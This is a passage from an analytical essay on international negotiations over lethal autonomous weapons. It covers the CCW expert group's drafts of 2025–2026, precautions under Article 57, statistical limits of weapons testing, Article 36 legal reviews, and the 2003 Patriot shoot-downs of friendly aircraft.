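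Other wording from 2019 comes closer to imposing duties. Under another guiding principle, people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, and this should be considered across the entire life cycle. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate read out a sentence on risk from the group's 2019 report. Under that sentence, the risk of civilian casualties, and precautions to reduce it, "must be considered" during design, development, testing and deployment. The duty is only to consider, so the engineers of the radar-attacking munition could have considered the risk of leaving out a radio, recorded it and left the radio out anyway.

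The 2023 report went further. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), it requires states to ensure compliance with their obligations under international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons. This requirement covers only the obligations a state already has, and few rules of IHL deal with how states design or develop weapons. The main rule for the development stage is the legal review required of parties to Additional Protocol I. A government that saw no other obligations during development could accept the 2023 requirement without changing anything it did.

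The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS was more specific. It mentioned the life cycle, or particular stages of it, in several places and with verbs of different strength:

- States "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except in minimal numbers for training and developing countermeasures.
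- States "must" take everything the text prohibits or requires into account when they design, develop and use these weapons.
- States "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle of LAWS".
- States "should" also review weapons and later modifications to them, test them, train their users and reduce bias, before deployment and, as applicable, throughout the life cycle.

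The third item can be read either way. The air force with the radar munition could say it had complied, because engineers, testers and a commander had each exercised some control at some stage. A critic could reply that control has to be present at every stage, and that the engineers failed when they left out any means of aborting an attack.

The last two items came under a heading that described them as additional to states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March 2026 session, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete that phrase because the campaign wanted a legally binding instrument. The December text was also only provisional, and opened with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

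### Keeping track of the paragraphs

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, according to UNODA's document list. In between, he issued "additional suggestions", which delegates debated in the first days of the final session. The paragraph numbers changed each time, and people often cited them without naming the version. When Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36, it meant a paragraph containing both the need for human control and a list of measures. Delegates who cited paragraph 36 that week usually meant only the statement of need, because the chair had moved the measures to paragraph 38.

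| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Chair's suggestions, August | Revised draft, 3 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | III.4 | 34 | 34 | Deleted |
| Need for human judgement and control | III.6 | 36 | 36 | 35 |
| Measures of control | III.7 | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| Taking all the elements into account in design, development and use | III.8 | 37 | 48 | 47 |
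| Legal reviews | IV.1 and IV.2 | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Understanding the weapon through testing and training | IV.4 | 39 | 40 | 39 |

The table has no row for the sentence on human judgement and control "across the lifecycle". By September delegates were no longer debating it as a separate provision, and the phrase "across the life cycle" remained mainly in the opening words of other paragraphs.

### Why the order of the words mattered

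The July draft called for "human judgement and control" and made clear that this did not imply constant direct human control. The chair then proposed "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer describes "control".

Israel welcomed the change. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, its delegate said that the older phrase, presented as a single concept, strongly invites people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. The UK thought the new order better reflected how states control their armed forces and the equipment those forces use.

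Norway was very sceptical and called even the older phrase a major concession. Belgium recalled that many delegations, including its own, had started from "meaningful human control". Sri Lanka argued that a war crimes conviction depends on what a person intended and knew, so if control becomes a purely technical exercise, it will be much harder to hold a commander responsible when an algorithm fails. It said that putting judgement first would make clear that control exists to enforce a person's reasoning. China also wanted to return to the older word order.

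Several governments that preferred the older phrase, including Greece, Bulgaria and Canada, were willing to give it up if the next sentence still said that human beings exercise the control. With that sentence in place, the change matters less than the argument about it suggests. But the new wording makes it somewhat easier to treat a certification rule or a software boundary as control in its own right, which favours the view that measures taken early in the life cycle count as control.

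The adopted report kept the new order. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch said that the final version had narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL alone. If the chair's description is accurate, Human Rights Watch overstated the change, at least for this paragraph. The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security had told the group that the phrase the chair used would also cover various arms control treaties, for example.

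### American objections to "across the life cycle"

According to the United Nations transcript, the United States objected to the life-cycle wording in three places on 2 September. In the paragraph on legal reviews, it pointed out that Additional Protocol I names specific stages, and it preferred to reuse the guiding principle on legal reviews, which states had already negotiated. In the paragraph on understanding the weapon, it said that "across the life cycle" made no sense because testing is part of the life cycle. It also thought that "life cycle" made weapons sound like living things. Finally, it found the sentence extending responsibility across the life cycle unclear and wanted to delete it.

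The American reading of the Protocol is accurate, and the chair had worried about listing the stages after mentioning the life cycle. But the Protocol's drafters had no reason to consider weapons whose behaviour changes with a software update. Pakistan and Brazil therefore attached particular importance to a subparagraph on reviewing modifications. If engineers lower the radar munition's matching threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 three years after it enters service, that one change will make it attack objects that it would have ignored when the lawyers reviewed it.

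The United States proposed either deleting the subparagraph or narrowing it to say that states "should" review modifications that could make all use of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. The lower threshold would probably qualify for review, since it might make the munition too unreliable to use near a port. Brazil and Norway were both interested in the narrower wording, so the two sides were closer on updates than their argument over the phrase "life cycle" implies.

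They also had to decide how large a change should trigger a review. The December text referred to a "significant" impact on the weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects, and the chair's later suggestions referred to a "substantial" one. New Zealand objected that a state may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial, and suggested "material" as one alternative. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting the 3 September draft that he had used "material" throughout. This doesn't resolve New Zealand's objection, since a state may also need a review to find out whether the impact is material.

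### The clause on design, development and use

States disagreed more sharply over the paragraph linking all the elements to design, development and use. In December, the wording was that states "must" take the elements into account, but by August it had already weakened to "should". According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the United States, Russia and Israel asked for the paragraph to be deleted.

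Russia considered the paragraph unnecessary because the one on legal reviews already dealt with development. The United States said it was unclear what states were being asked to do, and added that the phrase "should be taken into account" weakened the legal obligations listed earlier. Israel argued that the elements differ in legal status and that many concern only one stage. Its delegate asked why anyone should take the provisions on legal reviews into account when using a weapon.

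Israel's objection is the strongest, but redrafting could have addressed it. Norway proposed that the elements be taken into consideration "as applicable", and explained that the sentence would set out how the group intended states to use the elements, without imposing an obligation. Belgium preferred "must" but could accept a caveat distinguishing between obligations at different phases. Türkiye could accept "should" if the group removed or qualified an open-ended reference to "other possible measures".

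Russia's objection is less convincing. A legal review determines only whether using a weapon would be unlawful. Under the disputed paragraph, designers would also have considered measures such as timely deactivation. The radar munition could pass a legal review limited to open country, but an engineer who seriously considered timely deactivation would have had to rethink its lack of a radio. Russia wanted to add the 2019 sentence on considering risks during design, development, testing and deployment, so it had no objection to mentioning those stages. It called that sentence important partly because the group had already agreed to it by consensus.

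A separate paragraph would have restricted manufacturing, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer. It was the only part of the text that would have forbidden specific conduct before anyone used the weapon. Türkiye said that the paragraph would affect defence procurement and industrial policy, and that IHL imposes such bans only through special treaties, such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. South Korea wanted an exception for small quantities used in research, training and countermeasures, which the December version had largely provided. Russia thought the paragraph contradicted the one on legal reviews, since a proper review would already prevent states from producing such weapons. Norway replied that the two work together, because a review establishes that a weapon cannot comply with the law and the ban then prohibits the state from manufacturing it.

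The chair removed this paragraph from the 3 September draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He added that the subject might return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

India had argued the day before that the manufacturing paragraph was partly unnecessary because the final paragraph already covered design and development. This argument was reasonable while the draft included the final paragraph. The revised draft still included that paragraph, with wording that the chair said clarified its scope.

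### What the adopted report kept

Officially, the group adopted its report on 4 September. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late without missing a deadline, and Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

Accounts of the result seem to conflict. Human Rights Watch says the final version "removes references to design and development". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report contains a broad range of risk mitigation measures "relevant at various stages of the life cycle". He said these measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

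They are probably describing different provisions. The general paragraph that applied all the elements to design, development and use is gone, but measures for particular stages remain. The legal review is the clearest example. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed it among the provisions that still used "must", according to the United Nations transcript.

The paragraph numbers support this reading. In the 3 September draft, the elements ended at paragraph 47, so the recommendations should have started at 48. The next day Türkiye cited the recommendations as paragraph 46, so two earlier paragraphs had been removed. One came before the paragraph on legal reviews, which had moved from 38 to 37. The other came after the provisions on responsibility, where the paragraph on design, development and use had been.

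Human Rights Watch also says the final text cuts a reference to ethical considerations and the concepts of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting about deleted paragraphs and about fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, but called the common understandings "no minor feat".

After the deletions, the state would still have to consider a legal review of the radar munition, and the report would still encourage measures such as testing. But no general clause would call for the engineers to take the measures of control into account when deciding whether to install a radio.

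### Accepting early measures without early duties

The United States, Israel and, with some qualifications, Türkiye accept that measures early in the life cycle count, but resist general duties at those stages. Under all three states' positions, people can exercise much of their judgement before launch. Yet the United States and Israel asked the group to delete the paragraph on design and development, and Israel and Türkiye asked it to delete the one on manufacturing. Türkiye was more flexible about design and development, but before the adoption it stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

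Russia resisted both paragraphs without saying which early measures count. India's position is less clear, because it had reservations about the manufacturing ban but relied on the clause about design and development. India also proposed that states be required to trace weapons and keep records of them throughout their life cycle to prevent terrorists from acquiring them.

Norway accepts both ideas. It wanted the text to say that people may exercise control at different stages of the life cycle, and it tried to keep the clause on design and development. Sri Lanka's position is nearly the opposite of the American one. It wants human judgement and control throughout the life cycle but fears that "indirect" control would let programming before a mission replace supervision during it.

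There is a reasonable case for accepting some measures early in the life cycle without general duties at that stage. If a state tests a weapon badly, its commanders can't foresee the weapon's effects and so can't lawfully use it. The rules on attacks therefore put pressure on engineers without a separate rule for design. This works if commanders know what the engineers left out and are willing to refuse the weapon, but in wartime they may have nothing else to use. A government can also point to the early measures it took without having to explain those it omitted.

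On 2 September, Ireland's delegate offered a precedent for going further, pointing out that the CCW's amended protocol on mines contains technical design specifications that clearly go beyond general IHL. For example, it requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable, which their manufacturers have to ensure. The ICRC's delegate likewise noted that the protocol restates general rules and then adds restrictions suited to mines. States have therefore regulated the design of a weapon under this convention before, but only in a binding protocol.

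### The November 2026 mandate

The expert group recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

Support for negotiating an instrument was even wider at the UN General Assembly, where decisions do not require consensus. In October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for such negotiations. Anews reported that, according to the ICRC, 163 states supported that call.

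The review conference ended early on 21 November with a narrower result. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said the path to binding rules was "still open".

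Supporters of duties on design and manufacture can now propose the deleted paragraphs again, but they will need the agreement of the governments that had them removed.

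## Whether decisions before launch can replace decisions during an attack

Over the next two years, the expert group will probably keep debating how long people may rely on a judgement they made before launch. Part of the answer depends on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the precautions an attacker must take. The rest depends on how quickly a target's surroundings change and how well testing predicts what a weapon will do in them.

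### Constant care and the duty to call off an attack

Article 57 imposes duties both before and during an attack. Its first paragraph requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, which include manoeuvres as well as attacks. The second paragraph lists precautions that planners and commanders must take before an attack. It then requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

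The case for reassessment rests on the word "constant". Jensen (2020), who helped write the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, says in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the manual treats this as a continuing duty that requires awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also publishes guidance on IHL, concludes that attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. Norway told the expert group much the same. In the radar example, the commander makes her estimate at 06:00 and the families stop their cars at 06:25. On this reading, nobody may rely on her estimate after the cars stop.

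The condition "becomes apparent" matters a great deal for weapons that send nothing back. The operator knows about the cars only because a reconnaissance drone happens to be overhead, and without it the duty to cancel would never arise. The duty of constant care fills part of this gap, since a force that launches a munition for 90 minutes and makes no attempt to watch the area is hardly maintaining awareness of the situation. But *Principle of precautions*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that constant care is an obligation of conduct that grows with the risk to civilians. A commander could therefore argue that it requires very little over empty desert.

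Jensen gives the fullest version of the reply. He points out that some attacks cannot be called off once they have begun, and quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace this problem back to the first rock thrown in anger. Until launch, the attacker must keep checking the facts and cancel if the attack becomes unlawful. On this view, nobody can do more after launch, so a commander takes care by choosing the place, time and weapon well.

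But a shell is in the air for about a minute, while the Harpy NG, a newer model of the Israeli radar-attacking munition, can fly for up to nine hours. Whether the comparison holds depends on when the attack begins. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. If the violence starts when the crew launches the munition, the 90-minute search is part of the attack, as a shell's flight is. If it starts when the munition dives, the attack has not begun during the search, and the duty to cancel lasts until 06:40. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, which exists because facts change between the decision and the harm. Under the first reading, civilians would have less protection the longer a weapon searched by itself.

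Jensen's case doesn't depend on the rock, because he also argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without specifying that a person must carry it out. He says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. He regards this as at least partly a design requirement, which the state should test during its legal review. The radar munition would fail that review unless its camera and software could recognise the families and break off the dive. Jensen rejects any general requirement for human judgement, but he asks more of the engineers than a government that accepts limits alone.

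Jensen reads the third paragraph of Article 57 just as strictly. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least, and he accepts that an autonomous weapon would have to make this choice correctly. The radar munition dives at the first radar that transmits, whatever the danger to civilians. The commander can make the choice in advance by drawing her area around the radar that can be attacked with less danger to civilians, but only if she knows where both radars are, and they are mobile.

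Jensen also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot attacks a position he can't see because of bad weather. The pilot relies on his aircraft's computer, the weapon's guidance and the work of a targeting cell, including a lawyer, that approved the target earlier. This is good evidence that people who release weapons often depend on other people's judgements. It is weaker evidence that earlier decisions can replace decisions during an attack, because the cell approved one particular target and headquarters can presumably still reach the pilot by radio.

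Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, makes a more positive case for deciding early. Careful deliberation takes time, and someone who has three seconds to react, or has watched an empty ocean for hours, may judge worse than someone who thought the case through last week. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients state how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide. Before issuing one, commanders would work with the weapon in training, trials and simulations, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow each step. After an incident, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed.

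Unlike a patient, who decides what others may do to her, the families beside the radar agreed to nothing. There is also nobody on the spot who can set the directive aside, as a doctor could on noticing that the patient's situation isn't one she had in mind. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a scheme.

### How exposure grows with time

How much a commander gives up by deciding early depends on how likely the facts are to change. Suppose that groups of civilians enter an area randomly and independently, at an average rate of 0.2 groups an hour. The chance that at least one group arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−0.2t), which is about 3% for ten minutes and about 70% for six hours.

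A group that arrives may never go near a target, so an arrival won't necessarily lead to casualties. But the legal test is what the attacker should have expected. If an arrival is more likely than not during a munition's six-hour flight, the commander has to include it in her proportionality assessment before launch. If the chance is 3%, she can more reasonably plan on the road staying empty, although the law sets no threshold.

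The table's assumptions vary by row. The second row's assumption is that civilians are spread evenly, so a quarter of the area receives a quarter of the arrivals.

| Event | Average rate | Chance in 10 minutes | Chance in 90 minutes | Chance in 6 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians enter the whole area | 0.2 an hour | 3% | 26% | 70% |
| Civilians enter a quarter of the area | 0.05 an hour | 1% | 7% | 26% |
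| Civilians enter the whole area at a busy time | 2 an hour | 28% | 95% | almost 100% |
| An enemy radar transmits | 0.5 an hour | 8% | 53% | 95% |

Limits on area and duration both reduce the expected number of arrivals, so a commander can trade one for the other. A quarter of the area for six hours carries the same risk as the whole area for 90 minutes. Limits on target type reduce the share of arrivals that come near anything the munition would attack. If a narrow target profile cuts that share to one group in ten, the six-hour risk falls from 70% to 11%.

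Such limits can provide much of the protection that a supervisor would. Suppose a supervisor checks the area every ten minutes during a six-hour mission and can abort. If the munition strikes just before the next check, there is a 3% chance that a group has arrived unseen since the last one. A ten-minute mission with no supervision carries the same risk if the commander checks the area just before launch. This is a good argument for the American and Israeli approach, and it explains why there is little objection to the anti-tank shell whose submunitions search a small circle for a short time.

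Decisions before launch are a weaker substitute for decisions during an attack when the weapon is designed to wait for its target. If an enemy crew switches on its radar once every two hours on average, a ten-minute mission has only an 8% chance of catching it, while a six-hour mission has a 95% chance. A short time limit protects civilians, but it also makes the weapon less likely to catch the radar. A commander under pressure to clear a path for her aircraft will be tempted to choose the longer mission, which is when the ability to call it off would be most useful.

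The calculation also assumes a steady rate and independent arrivals, and both assumptions often fail in war. People flee together after shelling, or set out when a curfew ends. A commander who measured traffic at night and attacks at dawn may be using a rate of 0.2 per hour when the true rate is 2, and then even ten minutes carries a 28% risk. Her own attack may raise the rate, since the first explosion can send families onto the road or bring rescuers to the site while eleven other munitions are still circling. A supervisor with a link to the munitions could respond to these changes, which a timer set at 06:00 could not do.

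### What a clean test record shows

A commander who knew exactly who would enter the area would still need to know how the weapon would behave. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate said on 2 September 2026 that people can determine in advance that an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and that the determination is meaningful only if the weapon behaves that way consistently. Türkiye replied, in effect, that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a complex system, and asked for "adequately" predictable instead. This qualification is sensible, but someone then has to establish how predictable the weapon is, mostly by testing it.

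If testers run n independent trials of a weapon whose true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. When no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n when n is large. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A munition that fails in 1% of attacks would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials don't establish that.

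If each of the commander's twelve munitions had a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing, there would be an 11% chance that at least one did. An air force that used 500 of them in a war should expect about five such attacks. The testers would need 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of "below one in 1,000". A single failure among the original 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from just below 1% to about 1.6%.

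The trials must also be independent, which is difficult to achieve on a test range. Three hundred flights over one desert against the same six dummy radars are closer to six trials repeated fifty times. The testers could spread the flights over ten settings, such as snow, dusk and the edge of a town, but would then have only thirty in each. Thirty trials without an error support a claim that the error rate in that setting is below roughly 10%.

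A test also needs a correct answer to score against. Tests of distinction usually have one, because the object either was a military radar or wasn't, but tests of proportionality may not. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a system can learn these legal principles from examples, because learning requires precise labels and the law is vague by design. Two experienced commanders could disagree about whether a strike near a village was excessive, so testers can't simply count the munition's errors of proportionality. They can usefully measure how often it detects people nearby, but someone else must still weigh the expected harm to those people against the military advantage.

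### Conditions that the trials left out

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and a weapon's service record is limited in the same way. According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons where civilians were absent, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and often under supervision. The ICRC now sees a trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, they may be used. Decades of experience with Phalanx are therefore good evidence about its use at sea but very little evidence about the use of a munition over a town.

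*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) lists several reasons why AI makes this problem worse. Engineers may train a system on incomplete, biased or artificial data, and it may then act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. They also can't always explain a neural network's output. A weapon might distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests, but without an explanation, reviewers can't tell whether it relies on relevant features or on something particular to the test range. A weapon that relied on the colour of the sand, for example, would fail in other terrain.

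An enemy makes things worse because he doesn't choose conditions at random. Buchan mentions attackers who hack a system, or who alter how a school bus looks so that software classifies it as a military transport. Suppose the radar munition errs in one in a thousand ordinary situations, but always errs when a particular decoy stands beside a clinic. Once the enemy discovers this, he can put decoys beside clinics, and the average from testing no longer predicts how often the munition will err. Testers can partly compensate by employing a team to play the enemy, though the team has to be as inventive as the real enemy.

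A computer can simulate a million attacks overnight, which would bring the bound to three in a million, but only for simulated attacks. If nobody thought to program families who stop beside a parked radar vehicle, none of the runs would include them.

In September 2026, the chair explained to delegates that successive drafts had moved towards limiting testing to simulations, so that weapons would not be tested in battle. Mexico and Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored, according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine said that realistic simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The UK wanted simulations only "when necessary", because a state may be able to establish a weapon's performance by other means. Field trials away from any battlefield would be one such means, and they can reveal errors that both the simulator's programmers and the weapon's designers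 made.

A simulation can expose a failure in even a very complex weapon, and one serious failure may be reason enough to reject it. Stop Killer Robots therefore went a little too far when it warned in March 2026 that realistic simulations can indicate future behavior only for simpler, deterministic weapons. But if a weapon passes a simulation, testers can't infer that it will never fail, and this matters more as the number of situations it might meet increases.

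### How states review weapons

Military lawyers are supposed to consider all this in the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires. During the drafting, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons.

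Most parties to the Protocol apparently don't conduct reviews. More than 170 states have joined, but Buchan reports in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them, or roughly one party in ten at most. That figure may be out of date, and some states may conduct reviews without saying so. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six countries in continental Europe, including Germany and Norway. Israel and the United States are the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct reviews. Ukraine's delegate observed in September that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures and that some parties have none.

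The Protocol doesn't prescribe a method of review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official can conduct the review. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander may do so, although a commander will often lack the technical and legal expertise to assess AI. The reviewer first asks whether any treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon, then whether its normal or expected use, as opposed to possible misuse, would break a general rule. The review can be light while a state is only studying an idea, but should become more intensive during development. A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances.

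A review can approve a weapon with conditions. Australia's guide, for example, lets reviewers find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations". Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough terrain in the rain. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of these conditions. If the technical experts can't show that an AI weapon is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer may have to confine it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, the state may be unable to field the weapon.

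Legal reviewers generally leave distinction, proportionality and precautions in a particular attack to the commander, because she knows the battlefield better. They can only point out where the weapon makes these judgements harder. So a legal review can't replace the commander's judgement, and isn't meant to. But she may treat the review as proof that the attack is lawful while the reviewers assume that she will check, so that nobody weighs the harm to civilians.

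Outsiders can rarely tell how well any of this works. States usually keep their reviews secret. Buchan considers their reasons legitimate, but adds that secrecy leads to inconsistent standards and to doubts about whether reviews are rigorous. Because of this secrecy, the public also seldom learns how many trials a weapon went through or what failure rate the reviewers accepted. SIPRI (2015) saw the expense of testing autonomous functions as a strong reason for states to share information.

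Progress on sharing has been slow. Several states supported the exchange of review procedures in 2016, according to a paper by the campaign organisation Article 36 (2016). In September 2026 the UK still described the voluntary exchange of practice as the most valuable part of the group's draft provision on reviews, while the United Arab Emirates stressed that it must remain voluntary and protect national security and commercial secrets. The ICRC's older commentary on the Protocol is firmer on one point, holding that other parties can ask to be informed about a state's review procedures (ICRC, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). Knowing that a procedure exists reveals much less than seeing its test results, but it would be an improvement for most parties.

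### When an update requires a new review

A software update weakens the evidence behind an approval, because the 300 clean trials tested the old version. Engineers can run recorded sensor data through the new software with little effort and compare the results with the old version's. This will catch many mistakes, but only in the situations they recorded.

Buchan argues that a material change to an existing weapon makes it "new", so it needs another review. He counts modifying software that passively defends a military network so that it can pursue attackers into their own networks as a material change, but not making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. He rejects the idea that states must review AI weapons continuously. Australia's policy is broader and extends reviews of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition to service. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks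 to the review of cyber weapons for guidance, because they also keep changing after their first review.

US domestic policy appears stricter than the wording the United States proposed in Geneva. A Pentagon directive requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The Geneva proposal covered only modifications that could substantially affect whether or when a weapon's use is lawful. A government may reasonably do more at home than it wants in an international text, but the directive suggests that reviewing all modified weapons is workable.

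New Zealand objects that a state may need a review to find out whether a change is material. One fairly practical answer is that engineers could rerun a fixed set of tests before each release and send the results to the reviewers, who would open a full review if the weapon now attacked things it previously ignored. The reviewers should compare each new version with the last one they fully reviewed, not with the previous release. Ten updates that each lowered the radar munition's matching threshold by 0.025 might all look trivial, but together they would lower it from 0.95 to 0.7.

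Some approvals go out of date even when nobody has updated the weapon. In Buchan's view, a new treaty obligation requires a new review. The British defence ministry has said that it reviews a system again after any change in its "use or capability", which would cover an air force sending a munition it had tested in the desert to a country with many harbours and weather radars. The problem is worse for weapons that continue to learn after fielding, because they change without anyone releasing a new version for reviewers to examine.

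### Evidence that would move each side

Governments that rely mainly on judgement before launch should reconsider if strike records show that many unlawful or unintended strikes followed a change that someone noticed, or could easily have noticed, after launch. They should also reconsider if the failure rate in the field far exceeds the upper limit estimated from testing. Five failures in the first 100 attacks, for example, would be very hard to reconcile with a true failure rate below 1%. A military would detect this only if it kept monitoring the weapons in use, and the recent audit of Pentagon AI projects found that some officials didn't know whether anyone would do so.

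Governments that want reassessment after launch should relax that demand for a given type of mission if records of such missions showed that almost nothing relevant changed between launch and strike. They might also accept a weapon without a radio link if independent testers, free to use any tactic a determined enemy might, couldn't trick its software into continuing an attack on a target with civilians beside it. Evidence that supervisors seldom stop bad strikes even when they have a link would weaken the case for requiring one.

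None of these findings would settle whether an attack begins at launch or at the dive. States would have to agree on that or leave it to courts. But the empirical part of the dispute is smaller than diplomats' arguments make it seem, and a military could do a lot to resolve it by recording, for every strike, when a person last saw the target area and what had changed by the time of impact. For the radar munition, the only record of what had changed is in its camera, which is destroyed on impact.

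## Whether a supervising operator really controls the weapon

With a radio link, the operator in the radar example could have called off the attack, but only because he already had enough time, a clear view of the families and a fair idea of what the munition would do. Supervisors of real weapons often have much less time and know much less about the scene and what the weapon will do.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that supervisors must understand how the weapon selects targets, understand the situation around it, and be able to question its output. They add that supervisors should be able to abort. In practice, a supervisor needs time to reach a judgement, information about the target, an understanding of the machine, authority to stop it, and a working link to it. Some of the information has to come from outside the weapon,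 because an operator who sees only the machine's conclusion has nothing to check it against.

A supervisor who lacks any one of these five requirements can't reliably prevent a bad strike. If each were met in nine attacks out of ten, independently of the others, all five would be met in only about six out of ten.

### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

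The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight for them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

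The battery's crew had little chance of discovering the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

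The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the computer, and people who think a missile is coming at them have a strong reason not to wait. According to the RAF inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, put the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but even a minute is short for a crew with no second source of information.

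Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would recheck a target before Patriot could fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it.

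| Requirement | Tornado | F/A-18 | Imaginary radar munition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | About a minute, or under ten seconds according to Hawley | Launch followed the order automatically | Fifteen minutes |
| Information | A missile symbol and no reply to the challenge | A false missile track | Live video of the families |
| Understanding of the machine | Little training in spotting false alarms | Director didn't know, or forgot, that "ready" meant "fire" | Crew knew it would attack when the radar came on |
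| Authority to stop | Crew could hold fire | Director could stop the interceptor in flight | No use after launch |
| Working link | Weak link to headquarters | Orders reached the batteries | None |

In the usual terms, the Tornado crew was in the loop and the tactical director was on the loop. Both could have prevented the launch, but they lacked the information or understanding to see why they should.

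### What the inquiries blamed

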